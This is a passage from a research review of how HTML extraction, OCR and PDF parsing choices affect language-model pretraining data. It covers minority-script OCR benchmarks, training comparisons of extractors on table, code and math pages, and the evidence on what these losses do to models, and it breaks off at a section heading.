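| Arabic | 11 | 80.2 | 76.2 | 80.5 |
| South and Southeast Asian | 20 | 63.1 | 61.8 | 56.5 |
| Other, such as Greek and Armenian | 8 | 70.8 | 73.6 | 35.6 |

Scores for single languages can be lower still. The best Armenian score was 60.2, from dots.ocr, and HunyuanOCR scored 44.4. On the rendered sentences of GlotOCR Bench, dots.ocr had passed 93% of the Armenian texts. A clean image in a standard font is evidently much easier to read than a real Armenian PDF, so tests on rendered sentences may overstate how well models read documents in the scripts they know.

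The way the builders made the reference texts probably raises the scores as well. Models, including dots.ocr, wrote the first drafts, and human experts accepted or corrected them and discarded ambiguous cases. This removed 2,182 of 10,403 text blocks, or 21%. Amharic, Tibetan, Burmese and Sinhala each have nine or ten pages in the benchmark but no text blocks. The drafts were probably too poor to correct, which would mean the test leaves out the text that models read worst.

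Everyone who built *MORE* works for Tencent, which develops HunyuanOCR, and they disclose this. Some of their conclusions favour HunyuanOCR more than their results do. They write that it ranked first on tables, but it scored 78.6 and Gemini 3 scored 81.0. HunyuanOCR also produced some of the draft tables that the experts corrected, so the reference tables may resemble its output.

The main scores also come from pages already cut into blocks, whereas what a corpus builder processes is closer to whole pages. On whole pages, HunyuanOCR's overall score, which also covers elements such as tables and formulas, fell from 92.4 to 76.1, and it dropped from first place to fifth. dots.ocr came first with 80.7.

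### Photographed pages in 17 languages

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MDPBench*, tested parsers on photographed pages. They took 850 digital pages in 17 languages, printed them or showed them on a screen, and photographed each one three times. The photographs include bent paper, glare, shadows and odd camera angles. Each page's score averages text, table and formula measures.

| Model | Digital pages | Photographs | Latin-script languages | Other languages |
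|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4 | 85.1 | 88.4 | 84.1 |
| dots.mocr | 90.5 | 77.2 | 81.7 | 79.2 |
| olmOCR 2 | 79.9 | 67.2 | 76.7 | 63.3 |
| GLM-OCR | 77.9 | 63.7 | 78.7 | 54.3 |
| MinerU2.5 | 61.9 | 40.8 | 63.0 | 27.4 |

Scores were on average 17.8 points lower on photographs than on digital pages, and 14.0 points lower in languages with non-Latin scripts than in those with Latin scripts. The gap between scripts is less certain, because the pages differ between languages and some may have harder layouts. It also understates the problem for minority scripts, because the eight non-Latin languages include Hindi, Thai and Arabic but none written in a script from GlotOCR Bench's lowest tier.

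Even in these common scripts, some errors would be hard to find in a corpus. In Hindi, models dropped vowel signs. In Russian, they replaced Cyrillic letters with identical-looking Latin ones, so words look right but contain the wrong characters. In Thai, they put spaces inside words. One model read a Vietnamese page as Chinese, and several read two-column Arabic pages from left to right.

The team came from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the software company Kingsoft Office, and some members had worked on MonkeyOCR and dots.mocr, two of the tested parsers. Three of the tested models drafted the answers, and Gemini 3 Pro was used where they disagreed. People then corrected the drafts.

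### Tamil, Telugu and a small parser

A small model can read less common scripts. PaddleOCR-VL, made by the Chinese company Baidu, has only 0.9 billion parameters. Its developers, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), state in *Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing* that it supports 109 languages. They trained it on about 30 million images, including artificial ones made to fill gaps in the real data.

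Two teams outside Baidu have tested its parser on Tamil and Telugu, which each have tens of millions of speakers in southern India. Kargaran and colleagues, based mainly in Munich, measured the share of rendered sentences that it read almost perfectly. A team at Tencent, which makes a competing parser, measured edit similarity on blocks from real pages.

| Model | Tamil, rendered (Acc@5) | Telugu, rendered (Acc@5) | Tamil, real pages (similarity) | Telugu, real pages (similarity) |
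|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL | 98 | 81 | 77 | 89 |
| dots.ocr | 88 | 93 | 79 | 86 |
| HunyuanOCR | 65 | 35 | 76 | 62 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7 | 0 | 82 | 54 |

The two halves of the table are not directly comparable. The Munich team used a newer version of PaddleOCR-VL and a larger Qwen3-VL model than Tencent did, and *MORE* has only 10 blocks of text in Tamil and 14 in Telugu. Still, both teams found that PaddleOCR-VL reads Telugu far better than HunyuanOCR does. Qwen3-VL's Tamil scores vary greatly with the measure used, because a model can get most characters right and still produce hardly any sentences that are nearly free of errors.

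PaddleOCR-VL supports 109 languages, but in the Munich test it scored zero on Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Sinhala, Georgian, Armenian and Khmer. More surprisingly, it passed only 1% of the Devanagari sentences, although its output was nearly always in Devanagari. In Li and colleagues' test of single text blocks, it got about 22% of Hindi characters wrong, against 2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The published results for these three benchmarks include no model newer than spring 2026, and the only commercial models in GlotOCR Bench are a small version of Gemini and the older GPT-4.1. Current large models may well read more scripts, but the results are still a fair guide to corpora already made with RolmOCR and olmOCR.

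### Web text and reading accuracy

Kargaran and colleagues conclude that accuracy broadly follows how much of a script appeared in a model's pretraining data. They based their tiers on estimates of which languages are common on the web, a reasonable but rough proxy, and did not measure any model's pretraining data.

The table lists the number of FineWeb2 documents in each script's largest language beside Acc@5 on rendered sentences. This allows a finer check, although none of these models is known to have trained on FineWeb2.

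| Script | Documents in FineWeb2 (millions) | RolmOCR | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | dots.ocr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic | 699.1 | 75 | 89 | 86 |
| Thai | 35.9 | 33 | 68 | 81 |
| Devanagari | 22.1 | 70 | 94 | 90 |
| Bengali | 15.2 | 30 | 63 | 73 |
| Tamil | 5.5 | 3 | 99 | 88 |
| Khmer | 1.6 | 0 | 28 | 6 |
| Burmese | 1.6 | 0 | 32 | 13 |
| Sinhala | 1.2 | 0 | 74 | 89 |
| Ethiopic | 0.4 | 0 | 19 | 65 |

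RolmOCR's results fit the claim well. It could read some text in every script with at least 15 million documents and almost none in scripts with fewer. The results of the two stronger models fit it less well. dots.ocr passed 89% of the Sinhala sentences and 6% of the Khmer ones, although Sinhala has fewer documents. It also passed 69% in Thaana, the script of the Maldives, which has only a few hundred thousand inhabitants.

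Training images probably explain much of this. A developer can teach a model to read Sinhala by adding enough pictures of Sinhala text, regardless of what the web contains. PaddleOCR-VL's contrast between Tamil and Devanagari also suggests this. The shape of the script may matter too, since Khmer and Burmese both stack consonants vertically.

Scripts with a lot of web text also tend to have more scanned pages, labelled images and fonts, so it is hard to tell which of these a model lacks. Google's free font collection, which Kargaran and colleagues used, has 1,907 font families for Latin and a median of one for scripts in the lowest tier.

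Changing the letters on a page gives stronger evidence that models rely on learned knowledge of a language. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, compared five vision-language models with two traditional OCR programs on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When the researchers altered characters in a controlled way, the output of every vision-language model differed more from the displayed text than that of either traditional program. On real scans, the vision-language models also repeated themselves or switched to another script, which the traditional programs did not do.

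*When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, similarly concludes that most benchmarks use clean, modern pages, so part of a model's high score may come from predicting likely words. Word prediction helps little when the training data contains few words of the language.

The same tendency could make a model confuse two languages that share a script. *From Zero to OCR* reports that none of six widely used OCR services and programs supports Kashmiri, which has about 6.8 million speakers in India and, like Urdu, is written in a form of the Arabic script. The researchers suspect that a model pretrained on Urdu would read an unclear letter as whatever is most common in Urdu. They avoided such a model for this reason but didn't measure the effect. A script check like the one in GlotOCR Bench would miss this error because the output would still be in Arabic script.

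### Little text, poor reading, little new text

These findings suggest a feedback loop. A script with little text online gets little pretraining data, so models read it badly. They then extract little usable text from scanned books and documents in that script, and the next generation of models has no more data than the last. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

Corpus counts such as FineWeb2's measure the shortage of text in minority scripts, though not its cause, and the benchmarks measure how poorly models read those scripts. The claim that the shortage causes the poor reading is an inference from this correlation. Researchers could test it directly by training the same model on different amounts of, say, Khmer text, keeping the training images fixed, and comparing how well each version reads Khmer.

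In at least one documented case, poor reading led to little new text. This happened with the seven Indian languages that IndicLLMSuite's OCR service didn't support. *MORE* measures a related loss. Language identification software recognised the right language in 84% of dots.ocr's transcriptions but in only 26% of those by MinerU2.5, which had misread most of the text. The software would also make some mistakes on perfect text, so dots.ocr's errors don't account for all of the remaining 16%. Nobody has counted how many scanned pages exist in Khmer, Tibetan or Amharic, so the amount of text lost this way is unknown.

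Developers can make their own training images, as the builders of the Kashmiri system did, without waiting for the web to grow. Another way to work with little data is to merge models. *What Can Low Resource Languages Learn From Each Other?* (2026) found that separate OCR models for Indian languages learn very similar visual features in their lower layers and differ mainly in the higher ones. The merged model read 10 scripts better than the separate models did.

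Artificial images of text have to be made from existing text, and the rarest scripts have too little of it. Kargaran and colleagues couldn't find 100 sentences or single words to turn into images for 68 of their 158 scripts.

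## What changes when models are trained on differently extracted text

The benchmarks described so far measure how accurately software extracts text, not how much a model learns from it. To measure that, researchers have to train the same model on text from different extractors and compare the results, which takes a lot of computing. *Beyond a Single Extractor*, by Li and colleagues, is the fullest experiment of this kind. Each of its 7-billion-parameter models took about 3,700 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 processors to train on 138 billion tokens.

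Three other teams have run related experiments. Ma and colleagues compared their extractor, MinerU-HTML, with trafilatura. In *Nemotron-CC-Math*, Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) compared a new collection of mathematical web pages with three older ones. Hugging Face compared four ways of treating the tables in FinePDFs.

Ideally, the models in such a comparison would differ only in how their training text was extracted. The table lists any other differences and how many times each team repeated its runs.

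| Experiment | Model size | Training tokens | Other differences between the models | Repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, general text | 1 and 7 billion | 29 to 276 billion | Which pages passed the filters | Three runs for two extractors at the smaller size, none at the larger |
| Li and colleagues, table pages | 7 billion | 138 billion | How often the table pages had to repeat | None reported |
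| Ma and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 62 billion | Which pages passed the filters | None reported |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 8 billion | 100 or 300 billion, after 9 trillion | Choice of pages, amount of text, rewriting by a language model | None reported |
| Hugging Face, tables | 1.67 billion | 36 billion | What filled the place of deleted tables | None reported |

### The same pages through three extractors

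Li and colleagues extracted text from all the raw HTML behind the DCLM corpus three times, with resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText, and put each version through DCLM's filters and deduplication. One filter is a classifier that scores the quality of each page's text, and the team kept the top 11%.

Of the pages that survived in at least one of the three versions, 61% survived in only one, probably because the filters run on the extracted text. The school's page might pass with its table and fail without it, or the other way round. Deduplication also adds some differences by chance, since two versions may keep copies of the same article from different sites. This explains a small part of the 61%, because deduplicating the pooled versions again removed only 7 to 8% of the tokens.

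The extractors also differ in which websites their surviving pages come from. Among domains with at least 50 surviving pages across the three versions combined, 26.7% had at least 60% of their pages come from one extractor, and 7.6% had at least 80%. A builder who chooses an extractor is therefore also choosing, probably without knowing it, which websites contribute most to a model's training data.

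Pooling the three versions recovers many of these pages. When a page survived in more than one version, the team kept one copy, preferring resiliparse's text, then trafilatura's, then jusText's. The table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 276 billion tokens. CORE is DCLM's average over 22 general tests, and MMLU is a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

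| Text | Tokens available (billions) | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse, top 11% of pages | 386 | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| Resiliparse, top 18% | 650 | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| All three pooled, top 11% of each | 565 | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| All three pooled, top 15% for trafilatura and jusText | 662 | 47.6 | 50.8 |

The largest pool has 71% more tokens than resiliparse alone. A second round of deduplication would reduce the gain to 58%, though the team didn't train a model on the smaller pool. With the full pool, CORE stayed level and MMLU fell by about two points. Pooling did better than the easier alternative of loosening the filter on resiliparse's text, which gave about as many tokens but lowered MMLU by 5.5 points.

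Every model in this table was trained on 276 billion tokens, fewer than any of the corpora contain, so the results show that the extra pages are about as good as the original ones, but not that having more of them helps. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on progressively smaller samples, so that the text repeated. With a quarter of the original pages, resiliparse's text repeated 15 times and the model scored 30.8 on CORE, while the largest pool's text repeated 8.7 times and the model scored 33.5. With all of the pages, the largest pool's advantage disappeared (33.8, against 33.9 for resiliparse).

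The team's choice of single extractor made little difference on general tests. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens scored 42.6 with resiliparse, 41.9 with trafilatura and 41.2 with jusText. At 1 billion parameters, resiliparse came last instead of first. Three repeat runs at that size gave scores from 27.5 to 28.8 for resiliparse and from 27.7 to 29.6 for trafilatura, so a gap of about a point can easily be chance.

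The larger models' scores may be no steadier. Deduplicating the pooled text a second time raised the CORE score by 2.8 points for one way of pooling and lowered it by 1.3 for another, and removing duplicates does not obviously explain both changes.

### Training on table pages

General tests contain few tables, so Li and colleagues ran a separate experiment on pages that have them. They searched the raw HTML for tables with a header, a minimum number of rows and columns, and the same number of columns in each row. A classifier then removed pages whose tables were mostly product lists, forum threads or weather forecasts. Its examples of pages to keep came from sources such as Wikipedia and government websites.

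This is the cleanest comparison of the four studies because the team chose the pages before running any extractor on them. The same pages yielded 62 billion tokens with resiliparse, 59 billion with trafilatura and 21 billion with jusText, which removes most tables.

The team then trained models with 7 billion parameters on a mixture of 20% table pages and 80% ordinary DCLM text. They tested the models on 100 questions from WikiTableQuestions (WikiTQ), where a model might be given a table of liquids and have to name the one with the lowest boiling point. Each table was laid out in seven ways, including Markdown, HTML and plain rows.

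Li and colleagues first had to fix the existing scoring program. It turned each answer into a list and gave credit for every matching symbol, including the brackets and quotation marks, so a wrong one-word answer would still match four of the five symbols. They removed the list format, so their scores are much lower than the old program would have given.

| Extractor used for the table pages | 10% table pages | 20% table pages | 50% table pages |
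|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 10.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Trafilatura | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| jusText | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

A model trained without any added table pages scored 1.1, although it had seen twice as many tokens. The jusText result is a useful control because jusText keeps the prose around the tables but few of the tables. The model trained on that text learned almost nothing about reading tables, so resiliparse's gain must come mainly from the rows and cells.

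The gap between 11.9 and 3.7 is about eight questions in 100, and every model answered the same 100 questions, so a single comparison that small could mislead. But resiliparse led by at least 7.9 points at all three mixing ratios, with newly trained models for each. It also led in all seven layouts, including Markdown, the format trafilatura uses for tables.

jusText supplied only 21 billion tokens, but 20% of the training budget is about 28 billion, so some of its text had to be repeated. Repetition can't explain trafilatura's low score, because trafilatura supplied enough text for the two smaller ratios.

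### Repairing an existing model

Li and colleagues also tried to improve DCLM-7B-8k, which does about as well as Meta's Llama-3-8B on general tests but much worse on tables. They replaced the last stage of its training with a mixture that was 20% table pages, extracted with resiliparse. They then blended the new model's parameters with its earlier ones to limit the drop in general scores.

| Model | WikiTQ | CORE | MMLU |
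|---|---|---|---|
| Original DCLM-7B-8k | 5.0 | 56.0 | 63.7 |
| With table pages, no blending | 22.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 |
| With table pages, 85% new parameters | 22.4 | 55.7 | 62.7 |
| With table pages, 80% new parameters | 18.8 | 56.1 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.3 | 56.5 | 66.2 |

Training on the 85% blend closed 72% of the gap to Llama-3-8B and lowered the model's scores by 0.3 points on CORE and one point on MMLU. This suggests that a model's weakness with tables can come largely from its training data, and that fixing it doesn't require training from scratch. The result provides little evidence about extractors, because the team didn't try the same training with trafilatura's text. It also doesn't show why the original model was weak. DCLM's text came from resiliparse too, so its shortage of tables probably came from the filters and the choice of pages.

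### A smaller effect on code

The team ran a similar experiment with web pages that contain program code, such as tutorials and forum answers. A quarter of the training text was ordinary source code, another quarter was text that one of the extractors had pulled from these pages, and the rest was general web text. The team tested the models on HumanEval, in which a model completes short programs, here in five programming languages. The scores are the percentage of attempts that passed HumanEval's checks.

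| Extractor used for the code pages | Last stage of training an existing model | Training from the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 25.0 | 18.1 |
| Trafilatura | 24.0 | 18.6 |
| jusText | 21.4 | 16.1 |
| No code pages, more general text instead | 22.5 | 18.9 |

jusText's text was worse than no code pages at all in both experiments. It keeps a tutorial's explanations but often deletes the programs, so pages chosen for their code contributed little of it. Resiliparse and trafilatura were too close to separate with one run each.

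Li and colleagues suggest that resiliparse did slightly better in the first experiment because it preserves line breaks and indentation. The results for Python, the language most sensitive to indentation, don't support this. Models trained on trafilatura's text scored higher on Python both times, 28.0 against 26.7 and 23.2 against 20.5, although trafilatura often puts a whole program on one line. The models probably learned correct layout from ordinary source code, which made up a quarter of their training text. This may be one reason extraction matters less for code than for tables, which have no comparable second source in the mixture.

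### MinerU-HTML against trafilatura

Ma and colleagues extracted the pages in two Common Crawl archives from early 2023 with MinerU-HTML to make one corpus, AICC, and with trafilatura to make another, TfCC. After the same deduplication, language identification and quality rules were applied to both, AICC had 372 billion tokens and TfCC had 317 billion. For each corpus, the team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 62 billion of its tokens.

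The AICC model averaged 50.82% over 13 tests, and the TfCC model averaged 49.74%. The team calls this direct evidence that extraction quality matters, since the two corpora were processed identically after extraction. But Li and colleagues found that the same filters keep different pages when the text is extracted differently, so the gain may come from better text on the same pages, a different set of pages, or both.

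The gap of 1.08 points is also about as large as the differences between repeat runs of Li and colleagues' smaller models, though this comparison is rough because those models took different tests. Ma and colleagues published scores from 15 stages of training, and the AICC model was ahead at 14 of them, by an average of 0.66 points. This makes chance a less likely explanation, although the 15 measurements are not independent because they come from the same two models. Late in training, the AICC model's score fell by 0.82 points between two consecutive measurements.

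Most of the gain was in general knowledge, where the AICC model led the TfCC model by 1.93 points, compared with 0.49 in reasoning and 0.35 in reading comprehension. Ma and colleagues highlight a much larger lead in reading comprehension over a model trained on FineWeb, 42.37% against 36.68%, and connect it with MinerU-HTML's preservation of document structure. But the TfCC model, trained on trafilatura's text, scored 42.02% on the same tests, so almost all of the lead over FineWeb must have some other cause, such as the choice of archives or filters.

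None of the 13 tests focuses on reading tables or writing code, although tables and code are among the elements that MinerU-HTML preserves far better than trafilatura on WebMainBench. The experiment modestly supports the claim that the new extractor improves a model overall, but it doesn't test whether the model learned anything from the additional tables.

### Mathematical pages with their formulas restored

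Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, set out to show what older collections had lost. One of their examples is a textbook page on heat conduction that calculates how much ice melts in a cool box. The OpenWebMath version, made with the specially repaired extractor described earlier, is missing most of the formulas and several values. One passage reads "canned beverages at The inside of the box" because the temperature between the two sentences is missing. Only a bold equals sign remains of the formula for the rate of heat flow, Q/t = kA(T₂ − T₁)/d.

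The extracted text kept the page's table, which lists how well about 20 materials conduct heat, from silver (420) to Styrofoam (0.010). A model could learn these values from the page but not the formula that uses them.

Another example is a blog post about multiplying matrices. Three older collections, OpenWebMath, FineMath and MegaMath, keep the sentence that introduces the faster program but omit the program itself. The MegaMath version also has a multiple-choice question that isn't in the original post. The team chose these pages to illustrate its point, so they show what can happen but not how often.

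To avoid such losses, the team fetched the original HTML of 229.5 million pages from Common Crawl, all of which earlier projects had identified as mathematical. They converted each page with lynx, a text-only web browser that keeps formulas and the layout of code, but also menus. Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, then removed the clutter, rewrote formulas in LaTeX and corrected typing errors.

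To compare the collections, the team continued training a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters, drawing 30% of the text from one of the collections. The scores below are for MATH, a test of competition-style problems.

| Collection | MATH after 100 billion more tokens | MATH after 300 billion more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| MegaMath (smaller version, then larger) | 34.0 | 31.6 |
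| FineMath (stricter version, then looser) | 35.8 | 34.6 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math (stricter version, then looser) | 40.6 | 44.2 |

The headline gains range from 4.8 points over FineMath in the shorter experiment to 12.6 points over MegaMath in the longer one. Gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the models differed in much more than extraction.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found only 97,788 pages common to all four collections, too few for a training comparison. The collections also differ in size. In the shorter experiment, a model needed about 30 billion tokens of mathematics. The stricter version of FineMath has 9.6 billion, so it would have to repeat about three times, while the stricter version of Nemotron-CC-Math has 52 billion. Size can't fully explain the scores, since the larger version of MegaMath has 264 billion tokens and the model trained on it scored lowest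 in the longer experiment.

Phi-4's rewriting is harder to discount. An example on the heat-conduction page mistakenly describes boiling water in a pan as melting, while the Nemotron-CC-Math version correctly describes it as evaporating. An extractor would have copied the mistake, so the model learned partly from text that another model had edited.

The team's own tests suggest that the editing could affect results. They cleaned the same lynx output from a sample of 7 million documents with four different language models and trained on each version. MATH scores ranged from 36.6 with DeepSeek-V3 to 40.6 with Phi-4. Some of that 4-point difference may be chance, but it is almost as large as the smallest headline gain.

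Comparing the same pages across collections comes closer to isolating the effect of extraction, though it doesn't involve training. GPT-5.1 rated 100 pages that appear in all four collections, on scales from 0 to 3. Nemotron-CC-Math scored highest for preserving formulas (2.55, against 2.31 for FineMath) and code (3.00 against 2.50). It scored lower than FineMath for faithfulness to the original (2.44 against 2.63), which the team attributes to the rewriting. GPT-5.1 used the lynx text as the original, which favours Nemotron-CC-Math, the only collection made from lynx text.

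### Deleting every table from FinePDFs

The other experiments added or restored structured content, while Hugging Face tested whether to remove it. The simple rules that rebuilt the tables in FinePDFs had broken many of them. The team trained one small model on each of four versions of the dataset, in which they kept all the tables as they were, repaired the broken ones, deleted the broken ones, or deleted all the tables.

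The model trained on text with all the tables deleted scored best. The team suspected this was partly due to the tests, because only two of the tasks required understanding a table. They chose the second-best treatment, which was to repair the broken tables.

The result doesn't show whether correctly extracted tables help, because all the tables in the experiment came from the same weak method. A model may well learn more from prose than from a table whose headings sit above the wrong columns. Hugging Face would have needed a version of the data with correctly extracted tables to separate the effect of the damage from the effect of tables in general.

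Other experiments by the team suggest that some differences in extraction did affect scores on its tests. The team trained models on the output of seven PDF parsers and chose Docling because it consistently came first. PyMuPDF4LLM was close behind and nearly eight times faster. But keeping only the documents that the team's extraction-quality classifier rated highly gave almost the same scores as using no filter.

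### How a test set teaches builders to discard tables

When a model is trained on a fixed number of tokens, each table kept in the data displaces other text. If the tests mostly cover general knowledge and everyday reasoning, replacing tables with prose will usually raise the score, and the harm from losing tables will show up only in the few tasks that use them.

Hugging Face's method of combining results weakens that signal further. It ranked the models within each category of tasks and then averaged the ranks, so that no single task could dominate. Suppose it compared four treatments across six categories, one of them tables. If deleting all the tables ranks first in the five other categories and last in tables, its average rank is (5 × 1 + 4) / 6 = 1.5. If repairing the tables ranks second in those five categories and first in tables, its average rank is (5 × 2 + 1) / 6 = 1.83. Deletion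 ranks better overall, by the same margin whether the model trained without tables is slightly worse at reading them or can't read them at all.

The repair of DCLM-7B-8k is a measured example of the same problem. Before blending, the table pages lowered CORE by 2.3 points and MMLU by 1.4. A developer who looked only at those two scores would have rejected a change that raised WikiTQ from 5.0 to 22.7.

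Corpus builders adopted many current filters because of tests of this kind, including FineWeb's line rules, which count against tables. Later corpora and models that start from FineWeb's text also lack the tables those rules removed. This can happen without anyone deciding that tables are worthless, because the tests give builders no reason to keep them. A later builder working from the same text can't measure the value of the missing tables.

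Adding table tasks would help only if the builder reported their results separately. Hugging Face included table tasks, noticed there were too few, and overrode its own result. That took judgment that an automated search over filters wouldn't provide.

### Why the worst table score trained the best table reader

Resiliparse scored 0.02 for tables on WebMainBench, against 0.34 for trafilatura. But in Li and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on Resiliparse's text was about three times as good at reading tables as one trained on trafilatura's.

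Much of this contradiction arises because TEDS, the benchmark's table score, gives zero to any table in plain text, even if every cell is in place. A language model can still learn from such rows, so resiliparse's score of 0.02 is very weak evidence of how useful its text is for training.

This explains the benchmark's low score but not trafilatura's poor training result. Trafilatura normally writes tables in Markdown, which should make them easier to read, yet the model trained on its output scored only 2.6 points above the one trained without table pages. There are two main explanations.

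Trafilatura loses table cells. Li and colleagues give an example from an encyclopedia of the Pokémon games, a page that lists the moves a creature can learn. Trafilatura kept the column headings and almost none of the rows. Resiliparse kept the rows but damaged the numbers, probably because it fused each one with a hidden value that the site uses for sorting, so a power of 80 appears as "08080". A model can still learn from resiliparse's version which moves exist and what type each one has.

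The token counts are loosely consistent with this explanation. Trafilatura's text for the table pages was 5% shorter than resiliparse's, even though Markdown adds a vertical bar between cells. But trafilatura appears to have kept the tables on the other three pages that Li and colleagues display, and the two extractors' overall text scores on WebMainBench's table pages were nearly identical, at about 0.55. If trafilatura emptied only a minority of tables, lost cells alone are unlikely to explain why the model trained on its text ranked so close to the bottom.

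The other explanation is that the Markdown itself interferes with learning. Li and colleagues cite a similar observation by Meta, that Markdown markers could harm models trained mostly on web text. Li and colleagues tested whether the table pages clashed with the plain style of the surrounding DCLM text. Using trafilatura for both parts of the mixture scored 2.7, compared with 3.4 when resiliparse supplied the general text. This makes a clash of styles unlikely, but the markers could still slow learning in some other way. They also say they can't rule out that the extractors differ in how much text they keep around a table.

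Their experiment changed the cells and the markup together. Separating them would take four models, two of which already exist:

| | Rows with spaces between cells | Rows in Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Cells that resiliparse keeps | 11.9 | Not yet trained |
| Cells that trafilatura keeps | Not yet trained | 3.7 |

A program could take the tables from the original HTML, delete the cells that each extractor loses, and print the rest in either layout, keeping the surrounding text the same. If the lost cells cause the difference in scores, the top-right model should score about 12 and the bottom-left model about 4. If the Markdown causes it, those scores should be reversed. Intermediate scores would mean that both matter.

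Researchers could compare extractors without training a model. On a few thousand of the table pages, they could measure what share of the HTML table cells each extractor's output contains and how often a cell still shares a line with its neighbours. These measures would probably predict what a model can learn from a table better than TEDS does, because they would count preserved rows in any layout.

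Other fidelity scores have also failed to predict training results. Li and colleagues note that Bevendorff and colleagues found trafilatura matched human annotation much better than jusText, while Su and colleagues found that the two gave similar training results. This makes sense for general text if a model can tolerate some missing paragraphs and stray menus. It is less reassuring for tables, where jusText's omissions did matter when tested.

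### Minority scripts

None of these four studies tests how extraction affects a model's ability in a minority script. Li and colleagues worked only with English. AICC is multilingual, but all 13 of its tests are in English, as are the tests for Nemotron-CC-Math.

Hugging Face also trained models in French, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. These runs used 99 billion tokens each and compared the corpus at different stages of filtering, all after parsing. The team found that FinePDFs gave better results than FineWeb2 in every language tested except Russian. This comparison is between PDFs and web pages, so it doesn't show how a different extractor would have affected either. The results may not carry over to languages such as Khmer and Amharic, which have far less text online than Russian and Arabic.

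The experiment with small samples is the closest evidence on how much recovered text might help a model. Extra pages from other extractors made no clear difference when there was plenty of text, but they added 2.7 points when the text had to repeat many times. Training on a language with little text online always requires such repetition. FineWeb2 has about 0.7 billion words of Khmer, while the smallest English sample in that experiment had nearly 10 billion tokens. A recovered Khmer page could therefore help a model more than a recovered English page, though this is an inference from English results and assumes that the recovered text is readable.

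Researchers could test how extraction affects a model's Khmer by copying the design of the table experiment. They would select Khmer pages from the raw HTML, before any extractor had run, for instance by looking for Khmer characters. They would extract these pages in four ways: with jusText using its English stopword list, with jusText using no stopword list, with trafilatura and with resiliparse. They would then apply the same filters to each version, using a Khmer word splitter. Since there is too little Khmer text to train a model from scratch, they would continue training an existing multilingual model on each version and test it with questions written in Khmer.

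The experiment would need a modest amount of compute. Li and colleagues used 240 hours of H100 time to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens, far more text than the Khmer web could supply. Even with that much text, training on four versions with three runs each would take 2,880 hours, less than one of their larger models took.

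## What the losses may do to a model's knowledge, languages and values

The training experiments measured test scores, which are some way from anything a user would miss. To get from a damaged table to a worse model, four things have to be true:

1. Extraction loses a kind of content.
2. The rest of the training data doesn't replace it.
3. The model therefore lacks a fact or an ability.
4. People who use the model notice.

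Researchers have tested the first step often and the last hardly at all.

| | Lost in extraction | Not replaced | Model lacks it | Users notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Yes, on benchmark pages | True of the skill of reading tables, unknown for the facts in them | Yes, in experiments with 7-billion-parameter models | No direct evidence |
| Equations | Yes, on benchmark pages | Probably false for large models | Only in experiments that changed other things too | Evidence against, for the strongest models |
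| Minority scripts | Yes for scans, unknown for web pages | Partly true | Correlation only | Indirect evidence |

The evidence that these losses affect models is strongest for tables. Li and colleagues trained models on text that different extractors produced from the same pages, and found large differences in how well the models answered questions about tables. But those models had not gone through the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, which could include table questions and might close part of the gap.

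### What replaces the missing content

A fact in a lost table is often available elsewhere. Water's boiling point appears in ordinary sentences on many pages, so a model can learn it even if every copy of the school's table disappears. A model is less likely to learn figures that appear only in a lost table, such as the population of one district in an old census or a town's scale of parking fines. Nobody seems to have counted how many facts are of this kind. A model also can't learn from prose how to match a cell to its row and column headings, the skill that Li and colleagues tested.

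Developers have more substitutes for mathematics lost in extraction. Scientists who post papers on arXiv usually upload the LaTeX source, which preserves the equations, and projects such as OpenWebMath have recovered formulas from web pages. Developers also add solutions written by other models and train further on problems whose answers software can check.

Some of this works in smaller languages too. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes a Slovene model whose builders ran OCR on university theses and two Slovene journals of mathematics and physics, then used another language model to clean up the output. They also used about 1.6 billion tokens of training examples translated into Slovene.

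Missing equations have evidently not held back the strongest models, which by late 2026 were proving open mathematical conjectures. Their success doesn't show whether their developers extract formulas better than open projects do or make up for the damage later.

Outsiders can't tell whether extraction losses in commercial training data are larger or smaller than those in open corpora, because the leading laboratories don't publish their pipelines. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the origins of pretraining data "complex, layered, and opaque". Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports to see how developers had removed harmful text before training. The reports on Claude, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 didn't mention it. The survey didn't cover extraction, but a laboratory that doesn't describe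 its filters is unlikely to describe its HTML extractor.

Translated English is the usual substitute for missing text in minority scripts and smaller languages. The *IndicLLMSuite* pretraining collection has 251 billion tokens, and about 163 billion of them are English Wikimedia text machine-translated into 14 Indian languages. Some of those tokens are a second version of the translations in Latin letters. Sanskrit has 13.6 billion tokens of this kind and only 1.3 billion of other text. A model can learn Sanskrit grammar from the translations, but they cover only the topics that English-speaking editors chose. The seven languages that the team's OCR service didn't support received no translations either. One of them, Bodo, has 1.5 million tokens in total.

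### Where a model could learn norms

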